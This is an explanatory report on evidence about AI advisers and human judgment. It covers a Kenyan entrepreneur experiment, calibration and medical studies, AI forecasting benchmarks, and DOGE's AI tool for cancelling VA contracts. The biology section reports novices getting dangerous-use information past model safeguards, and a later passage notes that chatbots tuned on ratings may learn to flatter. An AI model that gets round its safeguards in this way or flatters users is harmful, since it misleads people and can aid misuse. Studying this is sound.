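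The researchers sorted the owners by sex and past performance, then assigned them at random within each group, so that most of the successful businesses would not end up on one side by chance. They gave 322 owners access to an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, with instructions to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources and to offer three to five practical suggestions per question. They told these owners that the AI might be wrong and that they should think carefully about which advice to follow.

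The other 318 owners received business guides from the International Labour Organization. The guides served as a control, because people who get any kind of help may try harder or answer surveys more positively. Earlier studies had found that such guides almost never affect a business, since hardly anyone reads them.

The experiment ran for about five months, from May to November 2023, but owners had the adviser for only about the last two months. They reported their revenue and profits in three surveys beforehand and four afterwards, and 97% completed all seven. The researchers combined weekly and monthly figures into one index of performance, measured in standard deviations.

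| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | None detectable |
| Below-median performance beforehand | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Above-median performance beforehand | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |

The adviser made no detectable difference on average, apparently because it helped the stronger businesses and harmed the weaker ones. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, puts the weaker owners' loss at nearly 10% and says more cautiously that the stronger owners "may have benefited by over 15%".

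### Same advice, different choices

The obvious explanation is that successful owners asked better questions, but the researchers found no sign of this. Weaker owners sent about 19 messages each and stronger owners about 16. Half the owners in each group who used the adviser received 15 suggestions or more. Otis and colleagues also trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49% of the time, which is worse than always naming the larger group, and it did no better with the AI's replies. (The test was not very sensitive, and a true accuracy of up to 58% would be consistent with it.)

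When weaker owners described recent changes to their business, 41% of those without AI mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those with AI. Stronger owners with AI more often described changes that suited their particular business. One found an alternative power source for blackouts, another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and a third started using a detergent that car-wash customers wanted.

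*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues) includes a long conversation between the AI adviser and a milk seller from the weaker half of participants. The seller had raised prices after a supplier did, and some customers had left. The adviser listed five responses, and the seller picked "flexible pricing options", including a free litre for anyone who bought ten. Later the seller asked what else to stock and chose cheese and yoghurt from another list. The adviser recommended asking customers first and starting with a small quantity. The seller then reported that there was no reliable supplier and that customers did not love the new products. When the seller asked for more ideas and explained that yoghurt had failed, the adviser first suggested making cheese.

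None of this advice is absurd, but whether it helps depends on facts the adviser did not have. Suppose the seller pays 50 shillings for a litre and charges 60. Ten litres bring a profit of 100 shillings, and giving away an eleventh costs 50. The offer halves the profit on every ten litres sold, so it raises total profit only if sales more than double. A shop that pays 30 shillings and charges 60 would need to sell only about 11% more to break even. The same offer could therefore hurt one business and help another, and the owner has to know the shop's profit margin to judge it.

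A fast-food seller from the stronger half of the sample argued with the adviser, writing that unusual dishes would cost more than low-income customers could pay and that passengers passing through a bus terminus were poor judges of a regular menu. The adviser then proposed cheaper dishes, small trials and asking the regulars. The two conversations show how an owner's knowledge can improve the advice, but they are only two examples, and the researchers do not report how either owner's profits changed.

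*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the different results to the owners' judgment in telling good AI advice from bad. That is plausible but not settled. Discounts and advertising were not generally a sign of a failing business, since about 55% of the stronger owners without AI mentioned them, slightly more than among the weaker owners with AI. Stronger owners also wrote longer answers, which may account for some of that difference. Still, the figures suggest that discounts hurt only some businesses, or that owners differed in how well they carried them out.

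Otis and colleagues also changed their explanation for why weaker owners did worse. In a February 2024 draft, they concluded that these owners had asked about harder problems, such as impending bankruptcy, which no adviser could easily solve. The evidence was borderline, and in later versions they found no clear difference in the questions and instead pointed to which advice the owners chose. They had announced the comparison of weaker and stronger businesses in advance, but their analysis of the messages was exploratory.

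### How much the Kenyan result proves

The loss is better established than the gain. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the weaker owners' loss and 0.09 for the stronger owners' gain, so only the loss is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The difference between the two groups is also significant. Of the four versions of the index that the researchers registered in advance, those using a scale resembling a logarithm gave the weakest results. The researchers give good reasons for distrusting that scale, which is very sensitive to businesses that earned nothing, but the result would be more convincing if it were repeated.

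Owners reported their own profits, and nobody checked their books. The researchers wrote in a 2026 article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that 80% of participants had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool, but the experiment's tables show that 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week beforehand. If the tables are right, some of the control group probably had AI advice too, and the experiment measured the effect of adding a tailored, well-advertised adviser to whatever owners already used.

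The experiment did not compare the AI with a human mentor either. Otis and colleagues note in their 2024 draft that most studies of business training do not report results separately for weak and strong firms, so human advice may have the same uneven effect. The stronger owners gained about as much as owners do from successful training programmes, but the AI cost a few dollars per person instead of hundreds.

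The experiment tested one early adviser, built on GPT-4, which had short instructions and no access to its users' accounts. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and current models are far more capable. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the intervention was "just a few tweaks away" from being likely to help nearly everyone. He may be right, but no repeat of the experiment with a 2026 model appears to have been published.

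The result counts against the hope that AI advice automatically makes up for weak judgment. It is less informative about catastrophe, because the losses were modest and fell mostly on the owners themselves.

### Confidence and accuracy

People can still use an imperfect adviser safely if they know how far to trust the result. That requires calibration, a match between how confident they are and how often they are right. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each problem appeared beside a GPT-4o chat window, which participants had to use at least once before answering. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had got right.

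Participants using AI scored about 13 on average, three points more than people in an earlier study who worked on the same problems without AI. But they thought they had scored about 17, an overestimate of about four points. The earlier study was an imperfect comparison because it used different people at a different time. A second experiment, with 452 people, found the same pattern when the researchers recruited their own group without AI and paid participants for judging their scores accurately.

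Psychologists have often found that the least able people overestimate themselves most, although some statisticians think this is partly an artefact. In the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, this pattern disappeared among people using AI. AI reduced the differences in how well weak and strong reasoners judged themselves, but the group as a whole was still overconfident. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. This was a correlation, but it suggests that technical training may not make users more cautious. Fernandes and colleagues also cite experiments in which people overestimated the help they were getting from a sham AI that did nothing.

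Overconfidence can make a helpful tool harmful. Suppose a clerk refers a question to a lawyer whenever she thinks she has more than a 20% chance of getting it wrong. Without AI, she expects to get half of her 100 questions wrong, so she refers them all. With AI, like participants in the law-school study, she expects to get 15% wrong but actually gets 35% wrong. She therefore answers every question herself and makes 35 mistakes where she used to make none. AI makes her answers more accurate but her decisions about when to ask for help worse.

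Executives showed a similar tendency in a study that José Parra-Moyano and colleagues described in 2025. More than 300 managers and executives looked at the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and forecast what it would be a month later. Some then discussed the question with peers, others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone made a second forecast. Those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5 on average, while those who talked to each other lowered theirs by about $2. The ChatGPT group's final forecasts were less accurate.

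The accuracy result is weak evidence because the study used one stock and one-month forecasts. If a share costs $130 and typically moves by 14% in a month, or about $18, a $7 difference between two groups' forecasts is small by comparison, and chance could easily decide which group comes closer. If the price had jumped, the more optimistic group would have been closer. Recruiting more executives would not solve this, since they would all be forecasting the same share. The change in optimism is more informative because it doesn't depend on what the price did next. But the study compared ChatGPT with conversation, so some of the difference may be due to colleagues tempering each other's optimism, since they can disagree with one another in a way that a single chatbot does not.

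### Patients and novice biologists

A larger experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested chatbots as a source of medical advice. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some people used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

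When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than the control group. They chose the right course of action less than 44% of the time, compared with 56% for the models alone. Some users left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but left it out of their final answer.

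The models in that experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The result is still a reason not to judge an adviser by its own test scores. A patient without medical training may find it difficult to decide which symptoms to mention, and then to recognise the right answer among several plausible ones.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on difficult questions and design tasks, some relevant to dangerous viruses. ("In silico" means on a computer rather than in a laboratory.) The novices were about four times as accurate with a choice of several mid-2025 models as with the internet alone, though the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 6.9. On three of the four tests with expert results for comparison, novices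 with AI outscored experts without it, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question.

Zhang and colleagues also found that participants with AI were better calibrated than the controls. This result and the law-school study's can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Overconfidence is the gap between the share of answers people believe are right and the share that are, so it can shrink just because people get more answers right. Suppose both groups in the biology study thought they had got half their answers right, when the controls had got 10% right and the AI users 40%. The controls would be overconfident by 40 points and the AI users by 10, even though the AI users understood their own limits no better. In the law-school study, accuracy rose too little to match people's confidence. The biology participants could also compare answers from several models, and may have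 taken disagreement between models as a sign that an answer was doubtful.

As in the medical study, the models alone often did better than the novices who used them. But the novices still gained a lot from AI, while the patients gained nothing. The biology questions included all the relevant information, so users had less to leave out, and they had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

The biology study is also relevant to Amodei's worry that AI will give a trained biologist's skill to people without the training. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be put to dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. However, answering questions is much easier than making anything in a laboratory, and the study did not test whether people who gain the knowledge also become as cautious as years of training usually make people.

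### When advice makes up for weak judgment

Before the Kenyan experiment, most studies had found that AI helps weaker workers most. These studies usually used narrow tasks, such as drafting a press release or answering a customer, where users can often do better by copying the AI's text. A shopkeeper can't copy a pricing policy in the same way, because somebody has to choose it, adapt it and bear the loss if it fails.

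In the best-known early experiment, in 2023, researchers gave hundreds of management consultants GPT-4. Those who used it did much better work on tasks about a new product, and the weaker consultants gained most. But on a problem the researchers had chosen to mislead the model, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026) notes that there was almost no rigorous field evidence on AI and professional performance at the time, and that the study has only now appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The specific tasks that GPT-4 failed matter little today, but users face the same difficulty if they cannot tell which tasks the current model will fail.

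A small calculation shows when the user's own judgment matters. Suppose a good suggestion earns a business 10 units and a bad one costs it 10. An owner who picks at random has odds of choosing a good suggestion equal to the ratio of good to bad ones in the list. A good screener doubles those odds, and a poor one halves them, perhaps because bad suggestions look simple and familiar.

| Advice on offer | Average result per suggestion, poor screener | Random choice | Good screener |
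|---|---|---|---|
| Half good, bad ones cost 10 | −3.3 | 0 | +3.3 |
| 90% good, bad ones cost 10 | +6.4 | +8 | +8.9 |
| 90% good, bad ones cost 100 | −10 | −1 | +4.2 |

In the first row, as in the Kenyan result, the same advice helps one group and harms the other. An owner who adopts twice as many suggestions doubles the gain or the loss, so here the adviser amplifies the owner's existing judgment. In the second row, the advice has improved enough for everyone to benefit, and screening hardly matters. Optimists expect this from better models, and they may well be right about many everyday decisions. But if the few remaining mistakes are ten times as costly, as in the third row, a poor screener again does worse than with no adviser. Better advice may also make users check it less, an effect the table does not include.

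*The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* reports an experiment in which AI helped people of low ability most, but among people of equal ability it was more valuable to those who judged their own ability accurately. The largest gains went to people who knew their ability was low. The researchers calculated that if everyone judged their ability accurately, AI would reduce inequality in performance by nearly twice as much as it did. Fernandes and colleagues discuss a pooled analysis of earlier studies, which found that combining people with AI works best when the people are better at the task than the AI. When the AI is better, the combination tends to do worse than the AI alone, probably because people overrule it when they shouldn't.

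Evidence on who benefits in business is mixed. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the field, one study found that AI encouraged people to start a business most when they had no managerial experience. That does not contradict the Kenyan experiment, since starting a business is easier than making it profitable. If AI leads more inexperienced people to start businesses but does not help them choose well, it will increase the number of decisions without lowering the error rate. The review also describes research in which the link between using AI and unethical conduct at work was stronger among employees who cared less about being moral, a pattern close to what DeCelles and colleagues found about power.

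Feedback may be too slow or too noisy to teach users which advice to trust. If a shop's monthly profit typically varies by 20% for reasons the owner can't control, the owner would need to compare about 50 months before a change with 50 months after it to detect an 8% fall with reasonable confidence. The researchers could detect the loss in two months because they compared hundreds of businesses. The milk seller quickly learned that yoghurt did not sell, but would probably never find out whether the pricing advice was a mistake.

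Good results with AI can also hide a lack of learning. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT raised students' performance in mathematics practice by 48%, but on a later exam without it, those students scored 17% lower than a group that had never had it. The exam revealed the problem, but an official who always has AI available may never face such a test. The effects of a policy can also take years to appear, and by then it may be hard to tell whether the advice, the official or the economy was to blame.

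## AI forecasting and tools meant to improve decisions

Forecasts are easier to evaluate than advice, because nobody sees what would have happened without the advice. If an AI system gives a 70% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by June, anyone can check in July whether they did, and the system's accuracy over a few hundred such questions can be compared with a person's. By this measure, language models did worse than the general public in 2024 and about as well as the best human forecasters by the summer of 2026. This is the strongest evidence so far for the optimists' claim that AI can raise foresight directly.

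### How forecasts are scored

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 80% to a strike that happens and 30% to an election upset that doesn't, the scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, an average of 0.065. Someone who said 50% both times would score 0.25.

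Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%, where lower is better.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, now reports results as a Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Guessing 50% every time scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The two forecasts above would score about 74.5.

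### From 2024 to the summer of 2026

ForecastBench has two kinds of yes-or-no questions. A program generates "dataset" questions from statistics such as interest rates and share prices. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate how likely the events are. The main human comparison group is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

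The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the public's median forecast ranked second in 2024, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every language model, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, about a year's progress for the models, and projected that it would close in November 2026.

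It apparently closed sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of judgment because they often concern one-off events.

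The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters answered many questions in a hurry and did not work in teams, although they do best that way. These complaints are reasonable, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.

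Participants can see the market price when they forecast the benchmark's market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, calculated that simply copying this price would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index in August, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Cassi and the superforecasters seem to have done better than the price, but neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. The benchmark's own simple models, which can't search the news, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than tossing a coin. Ministers and company directors have no market price to copy for most of their decisions.

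*AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives good reasons to distrust several earlier claims of parity. They relied on questions whose answers were already known. A model may have absorbed the answer in training, or found it through a search engine that misdated an article. Metaculus runs a cleaner test, in which professional forecasters with strong records and the best AI entrants ("bots") answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. It compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

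score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability).

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* acknowledges that this is too small to distinguish from chance on 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Nine of the ten professionals still individually finished above every bot.

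AI entrants then did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public. An AI system came third in the spring. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth places on 5 September 2026, the first time an AI had won the Cup. Entrants forecast the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether governments would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a man in Texas, built the winning bot alone and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

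With hundreds of entrants, the winner is probably lucky as well as skilful, and the people who enter may not be the world's best forecasters. The Cup also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favours a bot that can reread the news every hour. That ability is useful, but it differs from seeing further ahead. Still, two organisers using different questions and different groups of people have found much the same thing, so it would be unreasonable to insist that AI can't forecast.

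### People forecasting with AI help

*AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested two versions of the assistant. One followed good forecasting practice, and the other was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events had happened before). Both versions improved accuracy, and the first looked clearly better only when the researchers excluded one unusual question in an unplanned analysis.

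The deliberately bad adviser helped a surprising amount, perhaps partly because almost any second opinion improves an amateur's guess, as it did in the experiments on advice. The control group had less of a second opinion to use, because its weaker model gave no numerical predictions. The experiment measured accuracy, but people whose accuracy improves can still become overconfident, as the law-school study found.

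Today's systems forecast far better than GPT-4 Turbo did, and the question now is how much a person adds to their forecasts. Professional forecasters already use AI for research, so the human forecasts in the recent contests also relied partly on AI. In spring 2026, the professionals and the bots did well on different questions, and averaging forecasts helps most when their errors differ.

### Rare harms and distant effects

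Most of the catastrophes in the pessimists' argument have never happened, and tournaments are a poor test of anyone's ability to foresee such events. If a chemical plant has a 1% chance of exploding this year, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says 0% has an expected score of 0.0100. That difference is 1/200 of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, and telling the two forecasters apart would take well over a thousand such questions. But if an explosion would cost $5 billion, the 1% forecast justifies spending up to $50 million to prevent it, while the 0% forecast justifies spending nothing.

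The logarithmic rule that Metaculus uses is harsher. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.01% loses 460 points to a rival who gave it 1%. Bot makers have sensibly limited how extreme their bots' probabilities can be, since one misread question can wipe out a season's gains. Among successful bots in autumn 2025, those with such limits tended to score better. But a bot that never goes below 1% gives the same forecast for a one-in-200 danger as for a one-in-a-million danger.

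Much of AI forecasters' success comes from finding and analysing base rates quickly, but new kinds of harm may have none. In 1930, for example, there was no base rate for refrigerants damaging the ozone layer, and in 1945 there was none for burning cities affecting the climate.

Effects that take years to appear raise a different problem, because forecasters can't learn from results that haven't arrived. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, also warned that habits that work over short periods may mislead over long ones, such as assuming that things change more slowly than you expect. Metaculus gives its own bots nearly the same rule, which is good advice for short-term questions. Its prompt tells them to put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time".

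ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but those that have resolved so far are mostly short-term. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found little to learn from old human forecasts either, because they were often too vague to check and forecasters seldom stated how confident they were. AI systems will still answer long-range questions. In a demonstration for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Its reasons were sensible, but nobody can score the forecast for another 14 years.

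Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts see this as a single mistake that affected many related questions, and expect the error to shrink. If they are wrong, AI forecasts are least reliable about the changes officials most need to prepare for.

### "What happens if we do this?"

Decision-makers usually want to know what their own choice would cause, whereas questions in forecasting tournaments are about what will happen. Even when past data can be used to predict perfectly what will happen, they can mislead about what a choice would cause, because they mix the effect of the choice with the reasons people had for making it.

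Suppose a labour ministry inspects factories. Inspecting a factory halves its accident risk, and the inspectors sensibly concentrate on the badly run ones.

| Type of factory | Inspected | Accident risk if inspected | Not inspected | Accident risk if not inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly run | 90 | 20% | 10 | 40% |
| Well run | 90 | 2% | 810 | 4% |
| All | 180 | 11% | 820 | 4.4% |

A forecaster who knows only whether a factory will be inspected should predict an 11% risk of an accident at a factory that will be inspected and a 4.4% risk at one that won't. Those forecasts would score well. But a minister who thought inspection caused the difference would abolish it, and the yearly number of accidents would rise from about 56 to 76.

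The remedy is to compare factories of the same type, and AI makes this much easier. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but not for a machine. At least one company already does something similar, though according to Astral Codex Ten nobody has studied how well it works. The comparison can only work if the forecaster knows which facts mattered. If inspectors act on a rumour that isn't in the database, the comparison will still be wrong.

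AI systems also have trouble with the simpler conditional form, "if this happens, how likely is that?" The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before Astral Codex Ten described the work, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is now using a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on. This lets them see the true effect of the decision, which they can't do with historical events, although real governments are more complicated than a game. A ministry can sometimes measure the effect of its inspections by choosing at random which factories to inspect.

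### Using a forecast

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An official could now check the likely consequences of a routine decision before making it, which used to be too slow and expensive.

Hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The forecasting company Mantic has also worked for the British government, and it tells a large American company how regulation in its industry may develop. These customers want to know how the world will affect them. A fund can get very good at predicting that without asking how its own actions will affect the world, which is the question that matters for the argument about judgment. A trader who foresees a grain shortage can profit from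 it, so accurate forecasting is a form of instrumental capability.

Someone must also choose which questions to forecast. Good Judgment found in trials that leading models, when writing forecasting questions, presupposed data that didn't exist and missed the political context that makes a question useful. Mantic's co-founder says that the most advanced systems can now formulate their own questions. Both companies have a commercial interest in the matter, and neither has published measurements to support its claim. If AI learns to choose questions well, it would remove one of the weaknesses exposed by the history of nuclear weapons, in which specialists calculated the effects they thought of but overlooked the smoke from fires.

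Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting firm, suggests that producing accurate forecasts may be easier than working out how to use them. An official who is given only a probability has little to argue with. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that crowd forecasts rarely come with their sources, models or base rates, and that this is a dealbreaker for many readers. AI forecasters can explain their reasoning at any length, which is an improvement, but a fluent explanation may also persuade people to trust a poor forecast. Better explanations would not have changed the minds of the Japanese ministers or the Exxon executives who had good forecasts and went ahead anyway.

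### Tools for reasoning, negotiation and advice

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes building AI tools now to improve collective decisions, so that the tools are widely used before progress accelerates. MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind tools that help people work out what is true, tools that help them make deals, and tools that advise on decisions.

There is some evidence for the first kind. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it. Participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging for anyone who, like Harris, thinks that evidence can change minds. But the researchers chose which side the model argued, and someone else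 could instruct a model to argue for a conspiracy theory.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested something closer to negotiation, also in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on a divisive public question. A model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members criticised the best one, and the model revised it. People preferred the model's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. However, the members had nothing at stake, whereas two governments bargaining over weapons will hide what they would accept and worry about who built the mediator.

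The Kenyan experiment suggests that a general adviser can help the people who need it least. Forecasting tools have one advantage over such an adviser because their makers can tune them against outcomes. A chatbot tuned on users' ratings may learn to flatter, but tuning on Brier scores does not reward a system for telling a minister what he hopes to hear. This protection works only while someone keeps scoring the forecasts, and only for questions whose outcomes become known.

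### Leaving problems to later AI

If AI advisers are improving this quickly, it may be sensible to wait and leave the hardest problems to later systems. If the number of AI workers grew 25-fold in a year, as the trends in the first section would allow, a study that takes 1,000 hours today would take 40 a year later, provided that the work can be shared out. Later systems would probably also do it better. Governments can store nuclear waste safely above ground for decades, for example, so a country may lose little by putting off the choice of a permanent site, and it may learn a lot in the meantime.

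Waiting for better advice can be a mistake if events may settle the matter first. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of choosing badly today and would have a 10% chance with next year's advisers. If there is a 5% chance that the matter will be settled badly in the meantime, waiting lowers the total risk to 14.5%. If that chance is 15%, waiting raises the total risk to 23.5%. Waiting reduces the risk only if the chance is below about 11%. The same improvement in advice can therefore justify waiting on some questions but not others, and the quality of the advice may matter less than how long the choice will stay open.

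MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of the most important choices belong to the second group, including whether a few people will control the most capable AI. They recommend keeping data centres and chip supply spread across democratic countries, and access to advanced systems open to many parties. A later AI adviser could not easily repair a failure here, because whoever had gained control would also control the adviser. Other dangers may arrive at the same time as the advice. A system able to design a good treaty on a new weapon might also be able to help design the weapon, and a laboratory could develop it before the treaty was ratified.

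However good the advice, people need time to read it, argue about it and vote. Suppose a public body takes 13 weeks to make a decision and spends one of them on research. An AI forecaster that finishes the research in ten minutes would shorten the process by less than 8%. The body could use the saved effort to examine 50 options instead of three, which might improve the decision a good deal without making it any faster. It could also plan for emergencies while nobody is in a hurry.

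MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing needless obstacles to using AI in government, and helping leaders understand the coming challenges early so they have less to learn in a crisis. They also want to improve the chances that the politicians and company heads with the most power over advanced AI are responsible, competent and accountable. That last recommendation would matter much less if better tools could reliably make up for poor leaders.

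## AI review of US government contracts and grants in 2025

In the spring of 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk ran for President Trump, used AI to help choose which government contracts and grants to end. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, one engineer built a tool to sort contracts. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, two staffers entered grant descriptions into ChatGPT. None of the three had worked in the field whose spending they reviewed.

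### The contract tool

In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. DOGE recruited Sahil Lavingia to help the VA with its review. He was a software engineer who had founded a small e-commerce company and had no experience of government or health care. ProPublica (2025), which obtained his code, reports that he started on 17 March and finished a first version of a tool for reviewing contracts the next day, using AI to help write it. He spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them.

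The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to classify the contract as "munchable" or not. "Munchable" was Lavingia's word for a contract that the VA could cancel. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which in a government contract is mostly summary. OpenAI had models that could process more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for.

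His instructions told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag "soft services", work that VA staff could easily do themselves, and anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). To prevent some mistakes, the instructions also exempted medical record systems and other health technology that directly supported care, according to Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, which reprints their opening lines. But the instructions didn't define DEI or "core medical/benefits", and they didn't tell the model how the VA works or which contracts the law requires.

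The model's clearest failure was valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or roughly $37 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in a public database. Anyone who sorted the list by value should also have been suspicious of more than a thousand identical figures.

Its reasons for cancelling contracts were often strange too. It flagged internet service for VA offices as "multiple layers removed" from patient care. It also flagged a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. After finding none of the details it was searching for, it treated the contract as administrative support.

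The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June the VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found that the tool had flagged at least two dozen of them. These included contracts to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, analyze blood samples for a VA study, and provide tools for measuring and improving nursing care.

### The human review

"I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," Lavingia told ProPublica. He said he gave VA employees a list with the flagged contracts at the top, that they corrected the wrong values, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He added that the VA would not end a service to veterans, or work it couldn't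 do itself, without a contingency plan.

The number of cancellations partly supports this defence. If the VA had ended fewer than 600 contracts in total, at least 70% of the flagged ones were still running in June, so officials had not cancelled everything on the list. But some of the remaining contracts may have been awaiting a decision, and employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final choices. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given staff only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters. It isn't clear whether staff had more time or space to object to the AI's choices.

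Review matters because even an accurate tool can produce a list that is mostly wrong. Suppose that 1% of 76,000 contracts are wasteful, and that a tool catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 2% of the rest. It would flag about 2,190 contracts, close to the number actually flagged, but some 1,500 of them would be mistakes. Reviewers who caught nine in ten of these mistakes would still cancel about 150 useful contracts. They would also need to know a good deal about hospitals because, like the Kenyan business owners, they would be choosing among suggestions that mostly sound reasonable.

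The VA never published enough for outsiders to check how good its reviewers were. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King wrote that a list of cancelled contracts they received in May, which was the department's own and not the tool's, was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", according to ProPublica. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, also doubted that anyone had properly checked whether the cancelled contracts were wasteful, and told ProPublica that "there's a lot of dominoes that go with canceling just one contract".

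### Could people have done it?

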